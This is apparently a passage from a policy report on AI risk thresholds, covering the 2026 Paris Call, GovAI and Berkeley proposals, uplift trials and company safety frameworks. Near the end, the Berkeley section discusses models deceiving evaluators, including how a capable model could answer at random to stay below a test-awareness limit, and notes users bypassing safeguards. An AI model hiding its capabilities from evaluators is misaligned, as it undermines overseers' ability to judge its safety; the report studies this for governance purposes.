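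The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. On 23 September, the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026).

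This activity led to the Paris Call of 9 November, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France arranged with governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI appear on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

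The signatories promised to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", with shared technical standards and testing methods. It would focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, a broader list than Seoul's. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, outsiders could compare models from different companies much more easily.

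But there are no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc noted. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but did not specify the level of risk that would trigger a shutdown. Under the four-part test, the Paris Call names broad kinds of harm and has a wide scope, but it lacks countable units, a maximum probability, a time period and a rule for when to stop. It describes the companies' Seoul pledge as groundwork and does not mention the ministers' plan for thresholds.

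| Document | Governments | US | China | UK | Content on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
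| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries by the second day | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | None, but a plan for a common framework for evaluating and managing risk |

The New Delhi declaration, which never refers to risk, is the only one of these declarations that both the United States and China have signed. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

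Bessent described a narrower agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The second capability from Seoul also concerns human control, so the two governments may be starting to agree on a harm to prevent. They have published neither a test for when a system has escaped control nor the consequences if one does.

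On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Britain wants to take international norms to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Neither initiative has yet produced a risk threshold.

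### National discretion or a shared limit

The argument for letting each country set its own limits is that voters in different countries may reasonably disagree about how to weigh the possible deaths from a risk against benefits such as new medicines. A national government answers to those voters and can enforce what it decides. The Paris Call partly reflects this view, since its signatories promised to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities".

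Scientific uncertainty is another reason to let countries use their own discretion. If nobody can estimate the risks well, a global limit adopted now could be badly wrong and hard to change, whereas countries that try different approaches can learn from each other. The aviation limit spread this way, from British to American regulators. Some governments also fear losing ground to a rival. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, told Zeff and colleagues that he hears the American president treating competition with China as the only thing that matters.

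The argument for a shared limit depends on harm that crosses borders. In a hypothetical case, one country allows its only developer a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, and another allows its only developer 1%. If both developers are at their limits, people in the cautious country face a yearly risk of about 1.01%. Even if their government banned frontier AI completely, the risk would still be 1%. When each government sets its own limit for this kind of harm, the most permissive country sets the level of risk for everyone, and each government has a reason not to impose costs on its own companies.

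*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers would need rigorous oversight to train models above a set amount of compute, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would move the decision to stop from developers to the institutes, which none of the summit texts does. The countries in the treaty would still have to agree on what level of risk is unacceptable.

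Countries could reconcile the two positions by agreeing on a shared maximum risk for disasters that spread across borders, while remaining free to set stricter limits or to make their own choices about domestic harms. The larger obstacle is that frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries. Nine of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul pledge are based in the United States, so leaving each country to set its own limits gives the US government most of the decisions about a risk that people everywhere would bear.

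## The Centre for the Governance of AI's proposal for risk thresholds

In June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published a paper making a detailed case for stating limits on frontier AI as risk thresholds. Participants in the OECD's consultation that year recommended the paper more often than any other source, according to Schuett and colleagues. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the GovAI paper.

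Koessler and colleagues argue that the aim is to limit risk, which risk thresholds do directly and capability thresholds do only by proxy. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper on risk thresholds does not propose a figure for acceptable risk. It uses 0.01% only as an illustration and concludes that acceptable levels still need to be defined.

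### How a risk threshold would decide a release

Under the proposal's sample threshold, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. To illustrate with invented numbers, X could be $10 billion in a year and Y could be 0.1. Suppose the yearly chance of such damage is 2% if a company does not release its new model. The company's analysts then compare three ways of releasing it.

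| Way of releasing the model | Yearly chance of $10 billion in damage | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 3.5% | 1.5 points | Do not release |
| Anyone can use it on the company's website, with filters | 2.3% | 0.3 points | Do not release |
| Only customers with a verified identity can use it | 2.05% | 0.05 points | Release |

The model has the same capabilities in all three rows, so a capability threshold alone could not distinguish between them. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people could use a system after its release.

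But every decision in the table depends on the analysts' estimates, and errors in them would take a long time to discover from experience. If the true increase for verified customers were 0.5 points, the company would have released a model whose added risk was five times its limit. The chance of ten years without a $10 billion attack would then be about 78%, compared with 81% if the estimate were right, so ten years without one would give the company almost no evidence about which figure was correct.

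### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies do not, for now, rely mainly on such estimates when they decide about a particular model. Their method has three steps:

1. The company defines risk thresholds.
2. It uses them to help set capability thresholds.
3. It relies primarily on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

The second step requires a risk model, which is an account of how a capability could lead to harm, with an estimate for each stage. The approach comes from other industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts in that study broke down a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole accident.

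A very simple risk model for the invented cyber threshold might assume that twenty criminal groups attempt a $10 billion attack each year, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the new AI model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. To keep the increase in this overall chance within 0.1 percentage points, each group's chance of success can rise only to about 0.105%. The company can therefore restate its limit on risk as a limit on uplift, allowing the AI model to improve an attacker's chance of success by about a twentieth.

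The analysts then need a test that shows when a model gives that much help. They might judge that a model would do so once it could break into a realistic copy of a corporate network without human guidance. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company can test each new model for it without re-estimating the yearly chance of an attack.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the model made attacks so cheap that forty groups tried each year, the total chance would rise to about 3.9%, even if no group became more skilled. A capability threshold therefore needs revision when attackers or defences change. Developers know their own models well but may know much less about criminals. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Risk Tiers* that bodies such as the national AI safety institutes should supply information about the threats, while companies test capabilities.

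Respondents to the OECD survey agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22 on the scale from −2 to 2), but gave only modest support to using them indirectly, to set capability thresholds (0.56).

### Choosing the level

Koessler and colleagues discuss several other choices that anyone filling in X and Y has to make: the scope of the threshold, the baseline for measuring an increase, the balance of harms and benefits, the cost of safeguards and the treatment of uncertainty.

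Schuett and colleagues asked respondents about four bases that other industries have used to set risk limits. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received nearly equal support. Respondents were neutral about revealed preferences (−0.02), meaning the level of risk that people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. That method has a weakness here, since drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

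Cost-benefit analysis can produce a very loose limit. In the invented example, an extra 0.1-point chance of $10 billion in damage is an expected harm of $10 million a year. If the model's benefits were worth $1 billion a year, a company that compared only the two sums could accept an increase of 10 percentage points, a hundred times the ceiling. A government might reasonably refuse to allow this, either because it gives extra weight to disasters or because the victims would not share in the benefits. Caputo and colleagues want companies to consider benefits alongside risks, but say benefits are still too hard to estimate for good comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and is hard to apply to harms that have no price.

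The cost of safeguards matters less directly if there are two limits. Ziosi and colleagues, citing the GovAI paper, report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If a plant's risk is between these limits, the operator must reduce it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Respondents to the OECD survey supported the same rule for AI (0.90). The rule would give a company a reason to keep improving its safeguards after its risk fell below the upper limit.

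Koessler and colleagues say regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, although they ask companies to start. The case for regulators is that the public bears much of the risk, while a company's managers answer mainly to its owners. Caputo and colleagues observed a year later that, in practice, governments were leaving this political question to the companies.

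Regulators could consult widely before they choose risk thresholds. The survey's respondents most wanted input from researchers (1.43) and civil society (1.28), followed by the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason to leave estimating risk to specialists, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

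### What a number adds

One advantage of a numerical limit is that it makes people decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Caputo and colleagues argue that defining an unacceptable level does this and also sharpens the debate.

Risk estimates also help a company choose safeguards. In the release table, identity checks reduce risk by 0.25 percentage points compared with open access to the website. The company can compare that with the reduction from better filters and spend its money on whichever reduces risk more. With only a capability threshold, it knows that it must add safeguards but not how much each one would reduce risk. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticise current practice, arguing that companies find it harder to justify and calibrate safeguards when their limits have no direct link to concrete harms.

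Regulators could also add up the risks from different developers, because society accepts their combined risk. But the sum is meaningful only if the developers use comparable methods. Two developers that both report an increase of 0.05 points may have made very different assumptions about the number of attackers. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend standardised risk management practices, as well as numbers where analysts can produce them.

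### Unreliable estimates and false precision

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made this case a month after the GovAI paper appeared, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay about forecasts of human extinction. They say a forecaster can rely on past cases, a trusted theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable record and no theory from which to calculate its probability, so forecasters have only their judgement to rely on.

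Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%, even though the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Track records would not settle the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who always gives the true probability from one who does the same but never goes below 1%.

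The objection is strong for extinction and weaker for some of the harms in company thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is more feasible to forecast AI's performance on benchmarks or its economic effects. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity may suit numerical limits, because defenders have records of past attacks and ways to report new ones, and because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. They think limits are much harder to set for loss of control, because the possible outcomes differ so widely. A government could therefore have good grounds for a numerical limit on AI-assisted cybercrime but no defensible number for loss of control.

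Companies cannot avoid judging how much risk to accept by refusing to estimate it. Stelling and colleagues make this common argument about one developer, which will operate with some tolerance for risk whether or not it writes one down. But this does not make the estimates any better. The three-step method also offers less protection than it seems to, because an error in the risk model carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to notice. If analysts wrongly assumed twenty attackers instead of forty, the company would repeat their mistake each time it relied on the network test, and the result would look objective.

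Even honest analysts can make an estimate look more precise than it is. For example, the 2.05% in the release table appears more exact than any real analyst could justify. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

Analysts can respond by giving a range. Where the range is unacceptably wide, Caputo and colleagues would replace numbers with scenarios, using the full version of a harmful scenario to mark the highest level of risk and partial versions to mark lower ones. A range is more honest than a single figure, but it does not settle whether to release the model if the limit falls inside it. For example, the increase for verified customers could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5 percentage points when the limit is 0.1. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore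 also say how confident the company has to be that the risk is below it.

### Incentives and politics

A company that profits from releasing a model has a reason to prefer a low estimate of its risk. Capability thresholds give some protection because, as the OECD site's report on the Paris discussions notes, governments and other outsiders can run capability tests too. Checking a company's guess about the number of future attackers is much harder.

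Under the three-step method, though, the company can instead bias the risk model by choosing assumptions that set the capability threshold well above its next model's capabilities. It could then pass every test honestly. Outside reviewers who saw only the tests would miss this, so they would need to see the risk model too. Respondents to the OECD survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold.

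Even an accurate risk estimate may not stop a company from releasing a model. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that multiple experts doubted companies would halt development after breaching a threshold, given competitive pressure. This is a good argument for legal enforcement, but not for choosing capability thresholds over risk thresholds, since a company under pressure could ignore either.

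The other main objection is political. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify its policies to the people they restrict, particularly when the policies burden some people more than others. A ban on downloadable models, for instance, would hurt the companies and researchers who use them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a ban illegitimate if its only basis is a probability estimate that reasonable people can reject.

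Supporters of numerical limits can answer that a vaguer limit contains the same political choice but is harder to challenge, because voters can argue about whether 0.1 percentage points is too much more easily than about what counts as "severe" or "acceptable". However, some harms cannot be expressed as a number. Caputo and colleagues give the examples of damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment.

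Koessler and colleagues account for these problems by recommending that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They would give the thresholds a more direct role if estimates became more reliable. Their sample sentence includes the harm and its maximum probability, two of the four parts of a quantified acceptable-risk level, and a company could add the third, a period and scope. But they deliberately leave open the fourth part, the decision that follows when the risk is too high. A company could exceed its risk threshold and still release a model that passed its capability tests.

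### What remained unsolved in 2026

Nearly two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found open problems at each stage of the process. They distinguish between questions on which experts lack consensus, practices that conflict with established risk management, and methods that organisations fail to apply well. The three steps of the GovAI method face all three kinds of problem.

The first step conflicts with current practice. Most frontier developers still use capability thresholds as their main test of acceptable risk, instead of setting a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm and deriving capability thresholds from it. Ziosi and colleagues leave open how a company could meaningfully tie its criteria to harms.

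On the second step, experts have not agreed on how to build a sufficiently comprehensive risk model. Capability tests provide part of the evidence but do not measure risk on their own. They may also understate what a model can do, because testers sometimes give it fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than real users would. Researchers have made some progress, including a set of nine risk models for cyberattacks, but Ziosi and colleagues call the field nascent.

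Jackson and colleagues reached a similar view in September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts. They found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, although European rules call for state-of-the-art methods. They also found that AI has no equivalent of the bounded list of failures that nuclear engineers can work from. One proposed method is a Bayesian network, a map of linked events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. Analysts can update the network with new test results, but experts must still supply many of the initial probabilities, and well-calibrated estimates are hard to get.

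Developers apply the third step inconsistently. Some treat a capability threshold as a point to stop, and others as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that two companies mean the same thing when they report that a model has reached a threshold.

The choice of baseline has become a bigger problem since 2024, and it directly affects GovAI's sample threshold because Y is an increase over a baseline. Developers' baselines vary between human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and a competitor's model. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks now allow them to reduce their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

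*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about measuring marginal risk against a baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 0.09 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. Each model stays within the hypothetical limit of 0.1 points, but together they add 0.9 points. If risk were measured against a fixed baseline from before the first release, the second model would take the total over the limit.

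A single model can also pose several risks, but Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks usually judge each risk separately and do not assess the total. A model could be just below the limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and there is no accepted method for judging whether the combined risk is tolerable. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model or whether a company could offset it by reducing another.

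Some researchers propose that developers justify each release with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the most ambitious version, the developer would argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. This would once again tie the release decision directly to a risk threshold. But engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

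A more modest way to deal with uncertainty is to add a safety margin, as researchers at Berkeley and others recommend. A company that thinks its estimates could be ten times too low could aim for an increase of no more than 0.01 percentage points when the limit is 0.1. Even the version for verified customers in the release table would then fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' capability thresholds often include no such margin.

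## Berkeley's recommendations on intolerable risk

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also tried to help companies and governments keep the Seoul promises. They proposed threshold wording for eight categories of risk and figures for some of them, whereas GovAI had left its sample threshold blank. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a working paper in November 2024 and held a workshop on it in December. The final version, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), came out in early 2025.

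The working paper covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. In the final version, Raman and colleagues added harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination by AI systems in healthcare or lending. They had come to see these harms as the most likely danger.

### Setting limits before the harm

Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause may be deliberate misuse, a system failure or an unintended chain of events.

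The definition does not mention probability, so a risk of severe harm seems to qualify however unlikely it is. That makes it closer to a definition of severe risk, and the thresholds have to separate the tolerable risks from the intolerable ones. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk, and would have regulators weigh risks against benefits only at lower levels of risk.

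The Berkeley researchers want thresholds set before any harm occurs because the damage could be devastating. Their discussion of misinformation suggests another reason, that people get used to harm. They argue that tolerance for misinformation has grown as social media has spread, so levels that might have seemed unacceptable a decade ago no longer do. Since evidence is scarce, they recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

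### The eight categories

| Category | When the risk becomes intolerable | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is "substantially more useful than baseline sources" for planning or carrying out an attack | Uplift over a baseline |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target | Capability; uplift |
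| Model autonomy | It can do research that is critical to improving models, copy itself or help develop lethal autonomous weapons, or it "substantially accelerates" research in sensitive fields | Capability; uplift for the last |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It outdoes existing techniques for fraud, or its misinformation causes "immediate severe harms" that could get worse as it spreads | Uplift; harm |
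| Deception | It can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety | Capability |
| Toxicity | It complies with requests for illegal content, or people can strongly link its output to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Observed behaviour; harm |
| Discrimination | It fails industry standards for fairness and produces "a substantial disparity in outcomes" | Observed behaviour and harm |
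| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups destitute | Capability and harm |

The limits that include a harm are hard to reconcile with the aim of acting in advance. A developer can test a model for bias before release, but nobody can observe a disparity in outcomes until hospitals or lenders use the model. Raman and colleagues recommend regular audits that compare outcomes between demographic groups, which can stop such a harm from growing but can't prevent it.

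Other thresholds are hard for a developer to act on. The toxicity threshold doesn't specify how often a model must produce illegal content to exceed it, so a model that did so once in a million attempts would exceed it. Most current models probably do. Whether a model exceeds the job-loss threshold depends partly on whether governments have introduced a basic income, which AI companies don't control.

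Raman and colleagues say that exceeding some thresholds should halt development or deployment, while exceeding others should lead to stronger risk management. For misinformation, they would bar a model from sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis if both its risk and the uncertainty about its answers are high. The same error rate might be acceptable in advice about house plants.

### Baselines and margins of safety

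Raman and colleagues measure uplift against what people can do without AI, usually with a web search. For skilled attackers, they suggest that this baseline also include specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not freely available online.

The Berkeley recommendations allow comparisons with other AI models as extra information, but not as the only baseline. They are strictest about open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer should therefore never justify an open release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from the previous release.

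The Berkeley researchers also say that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can get around filters with carefully worded prompts or remove them with further training. This departs from the Seoul pledge, which lets a company count its safeguards when it compares a model with its threshold. Ignoring safeguards avoids deciding which ones are "adequate", but it could block a model that good safeguards would have made acceptable.

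To leave a margin of safety, Raman and colleagues would set most limits at a "substantial" increase in risk, one step before a "severe" one. If the danger is a model that can copy itself, they would set the threshold several levels below that ability. To account for statistical uncertainty, they suggest that developers check either that the average estimate of uplift is below the limit or, more strictly, that the top of the confidence interval is below it.

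Raman and colleagues also recommend a stricter threshold when analysts have considered only a few kinds of harm, a rule they take from Koessler and colleagues. Aviation's strict limit for each failure condition follows similar logic.

However, an early limit on capability does not guarantee a limit on damage. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that bridge builders can estimate how bad a failure could be, while frontier developers do not know the bounds they are working within. If that is right, nobody can say how large the safety margin needs to be, which might be a reason to set the limit even earlier or not to build the model at all.

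### The weapons case study

Raman and colleagues apply these principles to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the most detailed of their three case studies. They begin with mixed evidence. In 2022, researchers modified a drug-discovery model, which then generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including some that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. By 2024, frontier models had matched PhD-level experts on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. But the models did worse when testers also assessed whether an attack would work in practice, and they still gave only limited help with carrying one out.

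The next step would be to estimate the probability of an attack, but Raman and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Even with a range that wide, other experts heavily disputed the study's assumptions.

They therefore recommend human uplift studies. One group of participants plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, another group also has the AI model, and experts score both sets of plans. The model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

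- raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises a plan's accuracy, completeness or a similar quality by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- takes non-experts at least halfway from their baseline to expert level, if that is a gain of at least 10 points.

The 25-point figure matches an early-warning threshold that Anthropic used when it tested its Claude 3 Opus model. Raman and colleagues call their recommendation provisional, and they do not derive the figure from an acceptable number of deaths or chance of an attack. It is also less cautious than it looks, because a model could raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 25% and still be just under the first limit. If five groups tried such an attack each year, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from about 5% to 76%. That model might exceed one of the other two limits, but the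 developer would have to run the tests for them to find out.

The choice of test can also change the result. Suppose non-experts score 30 with the internet and 50 with the model, while experts score 60. The 20-point gain is below the 25-point limit, but it is well over half of the 30-point gap between non-experts and experts. A developer would therefore find the risk intolerable only if it had recruited experts.

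### Would two assessors agree?

Like the UK government in 2023, Raman and colleagues want different evaluators to reach the same conclusion about a model, but their wording makes that difficult. The thresholds for five of the eight categories use "substantial" or "substantially", which they define generally as "something greater than detectable". Anthropic had used "substantial lowering of barriers" to describe a model that brings a non-expert up to expert level. Raman and colleagues would call that effect severe.

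Numbers help, but assessors must also agree on how to calculate them. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the model, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Claude scored 63%.

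The model's ratio was about 2.5, under Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for this trial. Its difference was 38 points, well over Berkeley's limit of 25. Neither measure is always stricter. If the scores had been 10% and 30%, the model would have exceeded Anthropic's limit but not Berkeley's.

The small groups add to the uncertainty. Each score had a margin of error of plus or minus 13 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true difference could be from about 20 to 56 points. Raman and colleagues would want a larger study when a range includes the limit, as this one does.

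Anthropic considered the result close enough to its limit that it could not rule out the need for its next level of safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards in May 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's finding of "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. The article, by the five researchers who wrote the Berkeley recommendations, argues that independent bodies should help set thresholds as well as check them, as they do for food and medicines.

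Developers do most of the measuring, but few of them run human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, though Raman and colleagues cite earlier ones by OpenAI and Meta.

Later evidence suggests that models have passed the halfway mark on some computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which supports Berkeley's advice not to rely on safeguards.

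These tasks did not include laboratory work, so they are weaker evidence about a complete attack. Studies of hands-on laboratory work have been rare and mostly very small or short, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Two assessors evaluating the same model could disagree about whether a computer test is enough to put it over a threshold that applies to any stage of an attack.

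The deception threshold has a different measurement problem, because a deceptive model could distort the test. As a proxy, Raman and colleagues propose measuring how often the model can tell whether it is in a test or in real use. A model that guesses would be right half the time. If it is right at least 60% of the time, they would stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned, meaning its goals match its developers' intentions.

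The usefulness of the 60% limit depends on the design of the test. If 60% of the examples came from tests, a model that always answered "test" would reach the limit without being able to tell the examples apart. A more capable model could stay below the limit by deliberately answering at random, which would score 50%. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and have much less confidence in the figure than in the general rule against deceiving evaluators.

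### Which harms belong in the intolerable class?

Most company frameworks cover a narrower set of risks, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Raman and colleagues argue that this focus leaves out harms that AI already causes and lets the industry avoid responsibility for them. Many small harms can also add up to a large one. A biased model used by thousands of lenders could shut a whole group out of credit, even if no single decision looks like a disaster. They add that what counts as catastrophic varies by place, since infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might cripple a poorer one.

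One argument for a narrow scope is that it fits the purpose of these frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes them as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, which conventional risk management may not handle adequately. Many developers have other policies for the remaining risks. A promise to stop is also easier to keep if it applies only in rare situations. If the intolerable class includes harms that nearly every model already causes, companies will have to either withdraw nearly all their models or keep offering models whose risks they have called intolerable.

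The two kinds of harm may also need different restrictions. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person lives, so it makes sense to restrict the model itself. Discrimination depends much more on how an organisation uses a model, so banning the model from loan decisions, for example, may be enough. Raman and colleagues partly accept this distinction when they recommend limits on particular uses. Their broad list is more convincing as a guide to what regulators should forbid than as a set of reasons to stop developing a model.

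### The missing ceiling and the later cyber work

None of the eight recommendations fully quantifies an acceptable level of risk. Raman and colleagues describe harms but do not set a limit in deaths or money. Their weapons threshold limits the increase in an attacker's chance of success, but not the chance that an attack happens. It applies to a single model and has no time period. Their recommendation on deception gives the clearest decision, which is to stop scaling. They say that thresholds should ideally include explicit risk tolerances and likelihood estimates, but their examples contain placeholders such as "x%".

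In January 2026 the Berkeley team tried to make its cyber threshold more measurable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticised companies for using yes-or-no cut-offs, unclear baselines and undefined words such as "meaningful". The 2025 recommendations share some of these faults. The revised threshold covers AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, judged by how easily defenders can block attacks and recover from them, or that causes a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat. Jackson and colleagues admit that this threshold also has some of the faults they criticised.

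Their solution is to break the threshold down into measurable parts and connect them in a Bayesian network. They illustrate this with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or money. In one study, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

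The risk from AI-written phishing messages depends on how many people have good defences. A test on a network can include those defences, but a test of the attacking model alone leaves them out and would suggest a large increase in danger. If every recipient had a filter that let through only about 28 of 1,000 AI-written messages, about 15 people would click. Without the filter, 1,000 traditional messages would get about 120 clicks.

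The network is still only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce. They suggest sorting the final estimate into categories from "low" to "intolerable", but do not say what probability would count as intolerable. They call that "a societal, not statistical, challenge", and warn that public agreement may come late because the people at risk from AI-enabled attacks have little say over the technology.

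## The limits in twelve companies' safety frameworks

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and each translated the Seoul pledge into limits differently. Most described abilities that a model must not have without strong safeguards. A few also specified an amount of harm. None stated how likely a given amount of harm would have to be for the company to stop.

### What the frameworks share

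METR's comparison checks each framework for nine elements. In the December 2025 version, METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the framework. Eleven explain how the company will protect model weights from theft. Nine specify when or how often the company will test a model, and only seven commit to drawing out its full capabilities during the tests. Without that commitment, a company may wrongly conclude that a model is below a limit.

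The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. They differ on other risks. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, Meta leaves out loss of control, and Cohere focuses on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code.

Even the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background as a novice, but Microsoft calls someone with a scientific or technical education a "medium-skilled actor" and has a separate, higher risk level for models that help people with little skill.

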